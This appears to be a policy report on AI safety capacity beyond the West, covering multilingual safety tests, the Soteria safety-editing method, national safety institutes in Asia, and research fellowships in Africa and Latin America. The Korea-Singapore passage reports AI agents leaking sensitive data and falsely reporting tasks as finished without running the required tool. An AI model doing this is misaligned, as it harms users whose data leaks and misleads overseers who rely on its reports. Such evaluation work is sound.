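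The check on the AI judge may be the more lasting result. The judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Usually the answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge passed it because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's hair, and the model explained what the test would need before recommending a lawyer. The judge passed this answer, but the human marker didn't. Japanese and Mandarin are high-resource languages, so a shortage of text can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Many of the other studies described here also rely on AI judges, some with much less human checking.

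The exercise also showed why translating the words is not enough. One Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But the evaluators were judging answers for people from Hong Kong living in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Helping was therefore legal, so the prompt could not show whether the model would assist with infringement.

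A later joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. It used two AI judges instead of one and translated not only the tasks but also the instructions to the agents and judges.

Neither exercise tested whether models would help with biological or chemical weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, public tests for these dangers and for advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. Developers acknowledged the wider shortage of tests in other languages in February 2026, when they signed commitments in New Delhi to develop evaluations for under-represented languages. A good test of bioweapons risk in Urdu needs someone who knows both virology and Urdu, and export rules may restrict who can see the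 questions. The test also has to account for where users live, because an answer that adds little danger in a country with strict controls on biological materials could be more dangerous in a country without them.

### A low-cost remedy, step by step

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT developed Soteria, a method meant to make a model safer in a given language by changing about 3 per cent of its parameters. It changes parameters in the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier words matter for predicting the next one.

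1. The researchers translate simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, into the target language. They give the model a few correct examples and record each head's average output.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, which confuses the model. Then they replace one head's output with the average they recorded and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. A large improvement means the head matters for that language.
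3. They repeat this for every head, average the results over all the tasks and select the heads with the largest effect.
4. They train a separate copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the original's parameters from the copy's. The difference shows, roughly, the direction in which parameters move when a model becomes more harmful.
5. They keep only the part of this difference that belongs to the selected heads' output weights, and move the original model the opposite way.

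The last step applies the formula M_safe = M − λH, where M is the original model, H is the retained part of the difference between the harmful copy and the original, and λ sets the size of the change. Suppose one of the selected weights is 0.50 in the original and 0.60 in the harmful copy. The difference is 0.10, so with λ at 0.5 the new weight is 0.45. Weights outside the selected heads stay the same.

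Banerjee and colleagues tried this on small versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, in 12 languages from English to Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. The models gave substantially fewer harmful answers in high-, medium- and low-resource languages, and did about as well as before on general tests. The method needs translations of a few simple tasks instead of thousands of new safety examples in each language. A university group in Kampala or Dhaka with modest hardware could probably repeat it.

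The method requires access to the model's weights, and the tests of it had limits. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the joint test shows how far an AI judge's ratings can differ from those of native speakers. The harmful requests came from general categories such as fraud and hate speech, so the results don't show whether a model would recognise an insult about caste. The researchers also tested each language separately, so it is unclear which heads to adjust when a speaker mixes Hindi with English.

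The main alternative is to train a model directly on safety examples in the language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) did this for 12 European languages. Large models kept their safe behaviour and their fluency, but smaller ones did worse, particularly in low-resource languages. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tried it in Hausa with a 7-billion-parameter model, and suggests that a larger model might have kept more of its ability in Hausa. The training examples were translated and adapted from English, so they may still have missed local harms.

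Developers can add a separate filter instead of retraining the model. *AfriGuard* (2026) trains one for African languages, partly because the standard categories of harm may not fit local situations. Like other filters, it suits hosted chatbots better than open-weight models.

All these remedies eventually need people who speak the language. Banerjee and colleagues describe one project that asked people from 11 cultures to judge answers on subjects such as migration, religion and corruption, then trained models on their judgements. Culturally harmful answers fell substantially, and the models often answered questions better. Singapore showed that such people can be found when it brought together more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries to probe models for stereotypes in their own languages. The participants recorded over 1,000 stereotypes, and according to the Frontier Model Forum,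 the exercise exposed biases about region, ethnicity and gender that affect particular communities.

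## How have Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India built public safety institutes?

Singapore's safety institute, which led the joint multilingual tests, is a research centre at a university. Japan, South Korea and India also set up safety institutes between February 2024 and January 2025, but each government chose a different kind of host.

| Country | Founded | Host | Published funding |
|---|---|---|---|
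| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a government IT agency, which runs a secretariat for 12 ministries and agencies | Over 80 billion won (about $55 million) |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre, announced before it became the safety institute |
| South Korea | 27 November 2024 | ETRI, a state electronics and telecommunications laboratory | 8.9 billion won (about $6 million) for 2026 |
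| India | January 2025 (announced) | The IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission, as a hub for universities | A share of the mission's roughly 104 billion rupees |

Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that the Japanese and Korean figures come from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a South Korean lawmaker. They aren't quite comparable, because the Japanese figure covers "related" spending after a supplementary budget and may include spending outside the institute.

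None of the four institutes can block the release of an AI model. South Korea's has the firmest legal basis, since Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it. But according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, its job under the Act is research, risk analysis and cooperation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends that parliament authorise the institute to test systems already in use and publish its findings.

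### South Korea's team inside a state laboratory

The Korean institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. By September 2026 its evaluation office had seven people, six of whom tested models. They check whether models will help with hacking or provide dangerous biological information, and whether safeguards can be bypassed. They have five servers, two of them rented, and Lee's office doubts that this is enough to test the largest models properly. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and about 14 times the Korean institute's budget.

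Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that the Korean institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published little more than their names and the subjects of the tests. People in the industry suspect that the institute was reluctant to show how Korean models compared with foreign ones. The science ministry, which oversees ETRI, is also leading a project to develop Korean foundation models, so poor results could embarrass the ministry.

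In the first evaluation the ministry published, Kanana Essence 1.5, from the Korean company Kakao, scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models were more than a year old by then.

A joint test with Singapore, published in June 2026, was more informative. Korean and Singaporean testers studied whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that did their tasks well could still look up, pass on or disclose information improperly. Some reported a task as finished without running the tool it required. The testers identified the models only as A, B and C, so the results, like CAICT's anonymised ratings, are of limited use to buyers. The director, Kim Myung-joo, says the institute will now publish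 nearly everything unless the company concerned refuses, but companies with bad results have the most reason to refuse.

The institute also lacks guaranteed access to models. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026, and the ministry signed others with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Five months later, in Kim Dong-won's interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), the director still named access before release as an unsolved problem. He said companies do not invite testers in just because the testers want to come. Britain is better placed, as its AI minister confirmed in October that it would keep early access to the latest models after reports that the White House had restricted that access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

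ETRI could lend the institute staff from the start, which is an advantage when specialists are scarce, but the institute doesn't control its own budget or appointments. Lee wants parliament to amend the Act to give it control of both. The institute has asked for a sealed facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. More money would help with servers, but it would not by itself give testers a right to early access to American models.

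### Japan's cross-ministry secretariat

Japan's institute, J-AISI, coordinates work done mostly by other organisations. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets its policy, and five research and technical bodies, including IPA, contribute expertise. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI reports about 30 staff, some part-time. The government's basic plan for AI, adopted in December 2025, calls for roughly doubling that number immediately, and Lee's office reports a long-term target of 200.

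J-AISI has no legal powers, but its closeness to the ministries gives it a way to gain authority. It plans to provide technical support for government investigations under Japan's AI Act into matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. Japanese companies give considerable weight to ministry guidance, so a J-AISI warning could influence them if a ministry repeats it. The arrangement also brings in people who know where AI is used, as more than 30 organisations have joined J-AISI's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment.

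However, J-AISI acknowledges that its structure makes a quick response difficult. It calls itself a "virtual organization", with several layers of governance and members that handle information under different rules. Funding for one project also passes from Japan's Cabinet Office to the economy ministry and then to IPA, which hires private companies. Civil-service pay makes it harder to recruit specialists. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo, according to J-AISI (2026). Appointments like this can bring in expertise that a government salary wouldn't buy, but they can also create conflicts of interest.

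J-AISI's main technical product so far is a free testing tool, released in September 2025 with its source code and data. Companies can use it to check their systems against J-AISI's safety guides, and about ten joined a group to suggest improvements. Because companies run the tests themselves, the results aren't independent evaluations. In March 2026, J-AISI still listed in-house model evaluation as a capability to develop.

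*JAI-Trust* (2026) describes J-AISI's plans for a national benchmark that would hide the questions, the marking criteria and the marks for individual answers, so that developers can't train their models to pass. But outsiders then couldn't spot a bad question, such as the Cantonese copyright prompt in the joint multilingual test.

The other project is run by NICT, a state communications laboratory that partners with J-AISI, and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet. They are building a platform that continually tests models with borderline questions instead of a fixed set, and aim to have it running in the next financial year, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

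Japan's priorities have also moved towards dangerous capabilities. In a June 2026 draft revision of its basic plan, Japan highlighted cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and promised more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers (Japan Herald, *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). In October, J-AISI and the Korean institute held their first joint technical workshop, a two-day meeting of 30 people, according to Akinai Kanehiro's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026).

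### Singapore's university centre

In May 2024, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, IMDA, made the existing Digital Trust Centre the country's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA and the National Research Foundation had already put S$50 million into the centre for work on subjects such as privacy and digital identity, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board. The institute initially focused on testing, safe model design, checking AI-generated content, and governance.

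A university suits this research because its scientists can publish, supervise students and work with foreign colleagues without turning every exchange into a diplomatic matter. IMDA remains a partner, so findings can also reach policymakers. Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes a role in evaluation, testing and governance, but the centre has no evident power to make a developer hand over a model.

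Singapore has partly made up for its size by coordinating work done by others. Besides the multilingual tests, it ran the agent test with Korea and hosted the meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. This approach gives a small institute access to native speakers and computers it doesn't have to pay for, but only while partners continue to take part.

Singapore's public funding for AI research looks secure. The Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) reports that the government will put more than S$1 billion into it through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities. That covers far more than safety testing, so the total is a poor guide to the institute's own budget.

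### India's hub and the summit

India's institute is the most dispersed of the four. The IT ministry coordinates and funds projects at universities and other organisations, an arrangement officials call "hub and spoke". In one project, the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras are developing Saakshya, a system to detect deepfakes. Its selection in 2025 shows the government's funding priorities, but doesn't yet show whether the system works.

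This design makes it easy to use existing talent. Soteria, for example, came from researchers at Kharagpur. But such a network has more difficulty responding to an urgent problem. If a developer offered each of the four institutes two weeks with an unreleased model, on condition that nobody leaked it, Korea would have a team ready but might not have enough servers. Japan would have to settle whose information rules applied. Singapore could probably start quickly if its university researchers had secure computers. India would first have to choose a university and arrange a contract, and by then the two weeks might be over.

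India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The international network of safety institutes held its fifth meeting alongside the summit and published a document on where its members agree and disagree about evaluation. Developers also signed commitments on under-represented languages at the summit, which give Indian universities an opportunity to write and mark tests in Hindi or Telugu.

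The summit's effect on India's institute is harder to see. Hosting it had not made India a member of the network by July 2026, when J-AISI's list of the ten members included Kenya but not India. A separate testing budget or a published evaluation of a frontier model would be better evidence that the summit had strengthened the institute than the number of leaders who attended.

Indian officials see the task as broader than testing. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also called for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data.

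One practical reason for this is that a university without chips or model weights can't test much. There is also a moral reason, because a health chatbot that works in English but gives dangerous advice in Odia is unsafe for Odia speakers. Okolo and Raji make a related point about countries that have to adopt models built around Western data and conditions. The argument also suits a government that wants to speak for the Global South and build its own AI industry.

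Access to computing power improves safety only if someone uses it for safety work. The Indian government said that by late 2025 its subsidised computing service had about 38,000 advanced chips, mostly for start-ups and researchers doing development work. If the service reserved 1 per cent for safety tests, Indian testers would have 380 chips. Korea's five servers would hold about 40, assuming the usual eight per server.

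### Training civil servants

All four institutes have limited authority, but civil servants elsewhere in government often have some. Without a new law, an official in Jakarta who buys a chatbot for the tax office can require a safety test in the contract and refuse to pay if the model fails, but she needs to know what to ask for.

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that was among the outside reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, trains civil servants in the region. Such training can reach governments that have no institute. J-AISI also takes part in training through Japan's development agency and a centre that teaches cybersecurity to officials from ASEAN countries. J-AISI's status report doesn't give attendance figures for the course or describe what officials did afterwards.

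Attendance would be a weak measure of the training's value, because civil servants change posts and a few days of teaching won't enable someone to judge whether a model can help make a pathogen. The training is more likely to improve procurement and help officials recognize when to call an expert. Comparing how many contracts included a safety test before a course and how many did afterward would show whether it had helped.

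### Do small institutes just repeat foreign tests?

Critics say that a small institute spends scarce money repeating tests already done in London or Washington. This is often a fair complaint about tests for hacking or biological weapons risks, because the danger is much the same in Seoul as in London, the tests are expensive, and a team of six is unlikely to find much that a team of more than 100 has missed. Kim Myung-joo considers Britain the leader in evaluation and says Korea is trying to catch up.

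He replies that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, so a foreign score can't show whether it is safe in Korea. The joint multilingual tests support him, though the differences they found were mostly modest. Some harms are also local. The telecommunications company KT and Korea University built a benchmark of 14,135 samples whose topics include rental fraud and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*.

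A company and a university built the benchmark, so local testing doesn't necessarily require a state institute. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help a swindler steal a tenant's deposit, but Korean and Japanese testers might disagree about what counts as a safe answer on Dokdo, which both countries claim. A public institute needs to keep national positions on such disputes separate from its safety scores.

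The need to test domestic models is a stronger argument for local institutes. The UK government has little reason to test a Kakao model that few people outside Korea will use, and Korea's institute has already tested one. Relying on foreign testers is also risky when their access to models depends on the US government. Even repeating a test can be worthwhile if it lets a government check a claim it would otherwise have to trust.

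A small institute would therefore do best to focus on domestic models, local languages and the services its citizens use, and repeat only a few of the expensive foreign tests. In November 2026 the Korean institute and the science ministry recruited 80 members of the public to report AI errors and dangers, which the institute will check and share with the companies concerned. A report that leads a developer to fix a flaw testers in London had missed would be better evidence for local testing than the list of 42 models.

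## How do researchers in Africa and Latin America enter the field?

Newcomers to the field in Africa and Latin America usually start in a local group, often one run by volunteers. They then take a part-time course, compete for a mentored fellowship and look for a paid post. People in Seoul or Tokyo can apply for a job testing AI models at a government institute. Africa had no such institute when Segun and colleagues surveyed the continent in 2025, and universities, civil society groups and Africans living abroad were doing much of its safety work.

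### From a reading group to a job

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024, offers or supports every stage except the last. BAISH's *Our Programs* describes a club that meets every other Thursday to hear a member present a paper, a 13-week introductory course, and a workshop where participants replicate recent research in code. Advanced students can then apply for AISAR, a six-month research scholarship at the University of Buenos Aires.

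The course already excludes some people. It meets on Fridays from 2:30 to 5 pm, which is difficult for anyone with an office job, and requires another two or three hours of reading a week. BAISH also asks for good English, although the course takes place in a Spanish-speaking city.

BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, an appeal for funds from 2026, gives figures for each stage.

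| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp community | Over 250 |
| Courses and workshop | Over 80 |
| Fellowships and training programmes elsewhere | 20 |
| AISAR scholarship | 6 in 2025, 15 in the next round |
| Full-time safety jobs | At least 5 |

Five jobs for 80 course participants would be about 6 per cent, but this isn't a true success rate, because the five include some of BAISH's own directors, who may never have taken the course, and many recent participants are probably still students. The figures for South Africa are similar. AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, has run two courses with over 100 participants each, and its director has helped at least ten people decide to move into AI safety. By comparison, Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that one American university group placed more than 15 members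 in safety roles in one academic year, which they call an outlier.

In Kenya, the main route is the ILINA Program, which looks for talented people from across Africa. It offered undergraduates a 12-week seminar in Nairobi or online, and said that its alumni had gone on to programmes such as the research fellowship at GovAI, a British centre for AI governance (ILINA Program, 2024). It now also runs a mostly remote fellowship for recent graduates, with seminars from April to June and a mentored project from August to November. ILINA claims a good record of placing Africans in leading organisations, but its fundraising appeal doesn't include how many people applied or found jobs.

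### The first Cape Town fellowship

The first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that it accepted ten people, about 1% of applicants. The fellows worked on how AI agents behave in groups, how AI might help people cooperate, and how people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over more decisions.

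AI Safety South Africa ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and oversaw the research. The other partners were the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative and the research organisation Principles of Intelligence (also known as PIBBSS). The mentors included Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto. None of the eight mentors the foundation names was at an African institution.

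Two fellows, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, built a tool to explore whether AI agents can draw out people's views and represent them faithfully in a group discussion. Omer Abead designed a benchmark to test whether an agent shares private information with other agents only when it is allowed to, a problem similar to the one Korean and Singaporean testers studied. Akash Kundu worked on when agents cooperate because they resemble one another.

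The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. With at least one from each country, six to eight of them came from outside Africa. According to a listing for the *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, at least 30 per cent of places were for people from South Africa. If the organisers kept to that, the cohort had three South Africans, one fellow from Sudan and six from other continents.

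This mix was deliberate, because the organisers wanted an international network centred on Cape Town. But anyone judging how much the fellowship builds African capacity should probably count four people instead of ten.

It is too early to know how the fellowship affected the fellows' careers. The foundation's June 2026 account describes their research but not their next jobs. The listing mentioned possible later posts at a new safety hub at the University of Cape Town. The clearest follow-up so far is another fellowship, PIBBSS's first winter programme, for which it chose Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027. This shows that the city can attract organisers again, but not that it can keep researchers.

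### Why people drop out

In Cape Town, most candidates were rejected at selection, and funding limited the number of places. When AI Safety South Africa appealed for more money, it had enough for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15. The more than 1,000 applicants included people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, so there were probably more than ten good candidates. The organization put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, so ten more places would have cost about $205,000.

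Pay also determines who can accept a place.

| Fellowship | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | Three months | $3,000 a month and accommodation |
| ILINA, 2026 | Seminars, then four months at 20 or more hours a week | $5,000 in total |
| AISAR, Buenos Aires | Six months at 20 hours a week | $600 a month |

These come to roughly $17, $14 and $7 an hour, assuming a 40-hour week in Cape Town and counting only the project phase at ILINA. The ILINA figure comes from a listing for its *Junior Research Fellowship*. ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asks for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, which the organisers say is in line with other fellowships on extreme risks from AI. BAISH budgets $3,000 a month for a senior full-time worker in Buenos Aires, so AISAR pays 40 per cent of that rate. This may be enough for a student who lives with her parents, but a graduate with children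 and an offer from a software company would find it hard to accept.

Computing power affects what newcomers study, perhaps more than whether they stay. It took up 2 per cent of the Cape Town budget, or about $400 a fellow, though the cloud company Lambda donated more. Anthropic gives each fellow in its programme about $15,000 of computing power a month. A few hundred dollars will pay for many conversations between existing models, but not for training a large model or testing frontier models extensively. Governance research needs little more than a laptop, which may be one reason it is prominent in African programmes.

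AI Safety South Africa also presents Cape Town as an option for researchers who can't enter other countries because of strict visa rules. This is plausible, but the organization doesn't say how many people lose places elsewhere because of visas. Remote fellowships avoid the visa problem, but fellows make fewer personal contacts, which is partly why ILINA wants money for travel to conferences.

The shortage of local jobs is harder to solve than any of these. A group like BAISH can prepare people for safety careers but can't employ many of them. It depends on 16 volunteers, and its grants can't be spent on salaries. Its directors have donated the money for a part-time operations lead and some community managers, and it was seeking $27,000 to fund one and a half senior posts for six months.

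### A plan for the continent

Segun and colleagues propose five measures for Africa:

- AI policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most vulnerable to economic and social harm
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages
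- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

The institute would test models developed in Africa, study the risks AI poses there and help governments respond. It would also seek access to enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The forum would have a mandate of at least ten years and publish an annual report. It would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states, which could give small countries more influence than they have alone.

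The African Union's 2024 AI strategy had already called for a yearly conference and an expert group, and the Union has since appointed the group. The institute would be a bigger step, and the proposal does not specify its host country, budget or legal powers. Without authority over developers, it would have the same weakness as the institutes in Asia.

To show the need for these measures, Segun and colleagues cite an index of responsible AI, which found activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. The index covers evidence from November 2021 to November 2023, so it leaves out later work such as South Africa's draft AI policy framework. It also counted limited evidence as activity. Kenya was the only country with evidence from all three of the sources considered, which were government frameworks, government actions and non-state groups, and part of its evidence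 was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy.

The closest thing to a continental institute so far is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town (UCT) and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched in September 2025. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign office fund it. The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* sets modest targets of at least six publications, training for 20 or more researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two.

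UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists a planned honours course in AI safety, workshops on red-teaming and a curriculum for African diplomats and policymakers. It also lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. These places may give some newcomers a local alternative to a short fellowship, but with only one doctoral place, opportunities remain limited for anyone who wants a research career.

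According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), a major part of the hub's current work concerns AI-related harms to women and girls. Its researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to classify and record these harms. Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation* reports that the hub will also develop tools to detect risks in several African languages. Little of this work overlaps with the Cape Town fellows' multi-agent research, though the same university supports both.

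### Is catastrophic risk a foreign priority?

Some African researchers argue that the field's interest in catastrophe draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. The University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025) quotes two of them. Jonathan Shock, who co-leads the hub, called existential risks important but said that election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs had received far less attention. Chinasa Okolo, who runs the research organisation Technecultura, said that Western-centred approaches dominate mainstream AI safety and often exclude "the lived realities of the Global South".

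Segun and colleagues give examples of such harms. Ugandan police said that facial-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its critics. OpenAI banned accounts that a self-described youth organisation was using to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Both cases show people using AI in worrying ways, but the second doesn't show that the comments changed any votes. Other examples are weaker. Segun and colleagues claim that AI-altered audio worsened ethnic tension before Kenya's 2022 election, but the BBC article they cite is about misinformation over academic qualifications.

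None of this shows that work on catastrophic risks displaces work on local harms. The Cape Town fellowship's main funders support research on advanced AI, so without the fellowship they would probably have funded similar research in another country rather than work on local harms. It is more plausible that catastrophic-risk work draws researchers away from local harms, because both need the same few specialists. Evidence of this would be researchers who left a project on biased credit scoring, for example, because only catastrophic-risk funders offered a salary.

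The suspicion of a foreign agenda has some basis. In its appeal for the fellowship, AI Safety South Africa listed among its aims shaping the African safety research agenda and channelling talent into subjects chosen by the Cooperative AI Foundation. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* includes among its suggested topics how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. That topic assumes they should be, before anyone has studied their circumstances. However, foreign money is a poor test of whose agenda it is, because Britain and Canada pay for the hub's work on local harms too.

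Defenders of work on catastrophic risk reply that poorer countries would suffer most and have the least influence over the companies creating the danger. At the hub's launch, the British official Emily Middleton said people in African countries were the most exposed to AI-related risks. But her examples were the digital divide, technology-enabled violence against women and unrepresentative training data, which support working on local harms at least as much as working on catastrophic risk.

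The best argument about exposure concerns disease. Segun and colleagues note that false information led people in the Democratic Republic of Congo to refuse treatment or attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak between 2018 and 2020. If someone used AI to help create a pathogen, weak health services and the same mistrust could make the epidemic deadlier there than in Europe. This argument relies on analogy rather than measurement, and it may not apply to other catastrophes. Okolo and Raji put internet use in Africa at 37 per cent, compared with 67 per cent worldwide, so some cyberattacks might do less direct damage there.

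There is stronger evidence that few African governments are in a position to argue for their own order of priorities. Kenya was the only African member of the international network of safety institutes in 2025, and most of the countries in the index had no recorded safety activity. This evidence doesn't show which risks those governments should put first.

Some projects serve both sides. For example, a good safety benchmark in Hausa or Amharic could test whether a model helps with election fraud and with biological weapons. In a later list of topics, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, the ILINA Program asks for work that turns test results and data on AI's effects in African countries into policy advice. This is a better starting point than trying to make governments more worried, because officials can check the data and may reach a different conclusion.

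### Local capacity or a route abroad?

Fellowships could make it easier for a country's best researchers to leave. Okolo and Raji explain that technology companies in richer countries offer salaries and resources that employers at home can't match. However, the 42 per cent migration figure they cite comes from 2023 data about AI in general, so it doesn't show how many safety researchers leave Africa or Latin America, or whether a fellowship made them more likely to go.

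BAISH prepares people for jobs "locally or abroad". The employers it names, such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, are foreign, but people who work for them remotely can stay in Buenos Aires, teach the next course and pay taxes in Argentina. PIBBSS says its past fellows have gone on to places including Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard. Those fellows came from earlier programmes, so their careers show what a successful fellow might hope for, but not what African fellows have done.

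Researchers who move abroad aren't always lost to their home country. Cecil Abungu, the coordinator of ILINA, is a doctoral student at Cambridge who took his first law degree in Nairobi (LawAI, *Cecil Abungu*). A count of emigrants would record him as a loss to Kenya, but he runs one of the main routes into the field for young Africans.

The design of a fellowship probably matters as well. AISAR pairs students with established researchers at their own university, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for it, partly to encourage safety research there. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* describes a three-month programme for four scholars who have a doctorate or are working towards one. One works for Ghana's National Identification Authority and another for the Zimbabwe Human Rights Commission. Both already have careers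 in Africa, and their employers could use what they learn. The programme concentrates on justice and governance, though, so it won't produce people who can test a frontier model.

To find out whether fellowships keep researchers in their home countries or help them move abroad, organisers would have to track both the people they accept and those they narrowly reject. They could ask each person after one, three and five years where they live, who employs them and whether they still work on AI safety. Suppose six of ten African fellows have moved abroad after five years. If six of the ten best rejected applicants have also moved, the fellowship probably had little effect on who left, but if only two have, it probably helped some of the fellows leave.

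A single cohort with about four African fellows is far too small for this comparison, so programmes in Cape Town, Nairobi and Buenos Aires would need to pool several years of results. They should also record what emigrants do for their home countries, such as supervising students or bringing in grants, and how many lasting local posts exist. The African Hub will provide an early test of how many local posts last when its initial three-year programme ends in 2028.

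## What do international programmes contribute?

The fellowships in Cape Town, Nairobi and Buenos Aires take a few people at a time. Governments and the United Nations now promise training on a larger scale, though mostly in how to use AI. Other international programmes share safety research or give rival governments a way to talk. These kinds of programme need to be judged by different measures, because a training scheme can meet all its targets without reducing any severe risk, and counting trainees would miss the value that an emergency line between two governments can have.

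| Programme | Main purpose | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Training, computing power and data for developing countries | 29 countries signed the agreement in July 2026 |
| China's 5,000 places | Training | Promised over five years |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Money for skills, data and computing power | Proposed |
| UN capacity-building network | Training | Over 20 states have nominated centres |
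| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Agreement among scientists | Five meetings since 2023 |
| Singapore Consensus | Shared research priorities | Published in May 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Summary of the evidence | Second edition in 2026 |
| US-China dialogue | Diplomacy | First session in September 2026 |

### How much of the training concerns safety?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Asia Society adds Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, among others, and notes that no major Western democracy signed. The members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", which leaves unclear how much of their effort will go to safety.

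The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) gives no curriculum or course length. If China shared the places equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get roughly 38, or fewer than eight a year. If one place in ten were for safety, each country would get less than one safety place a year.

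The rest of Xi's offer is clearly about AI adoption. China will set up centres for applying AI with six groups of countries, including ASEAN and the African Union, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. Good flood warnings can save many lives, but they won't help anyone test whether an AI model is dangerous.

The UN's plans have a similar balance. In July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Safety testers need all three, but so do people building chatbots. The dialogue drew more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments, which will decide whom to send on the courses, ranked capacity building first.

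The Fund also has no assured income. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building among the UN's earlier steps. If the Fund relies on voluntary payments, rich states can decline to contribute. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down after ten years. His successor will therefore have to ask for the money.

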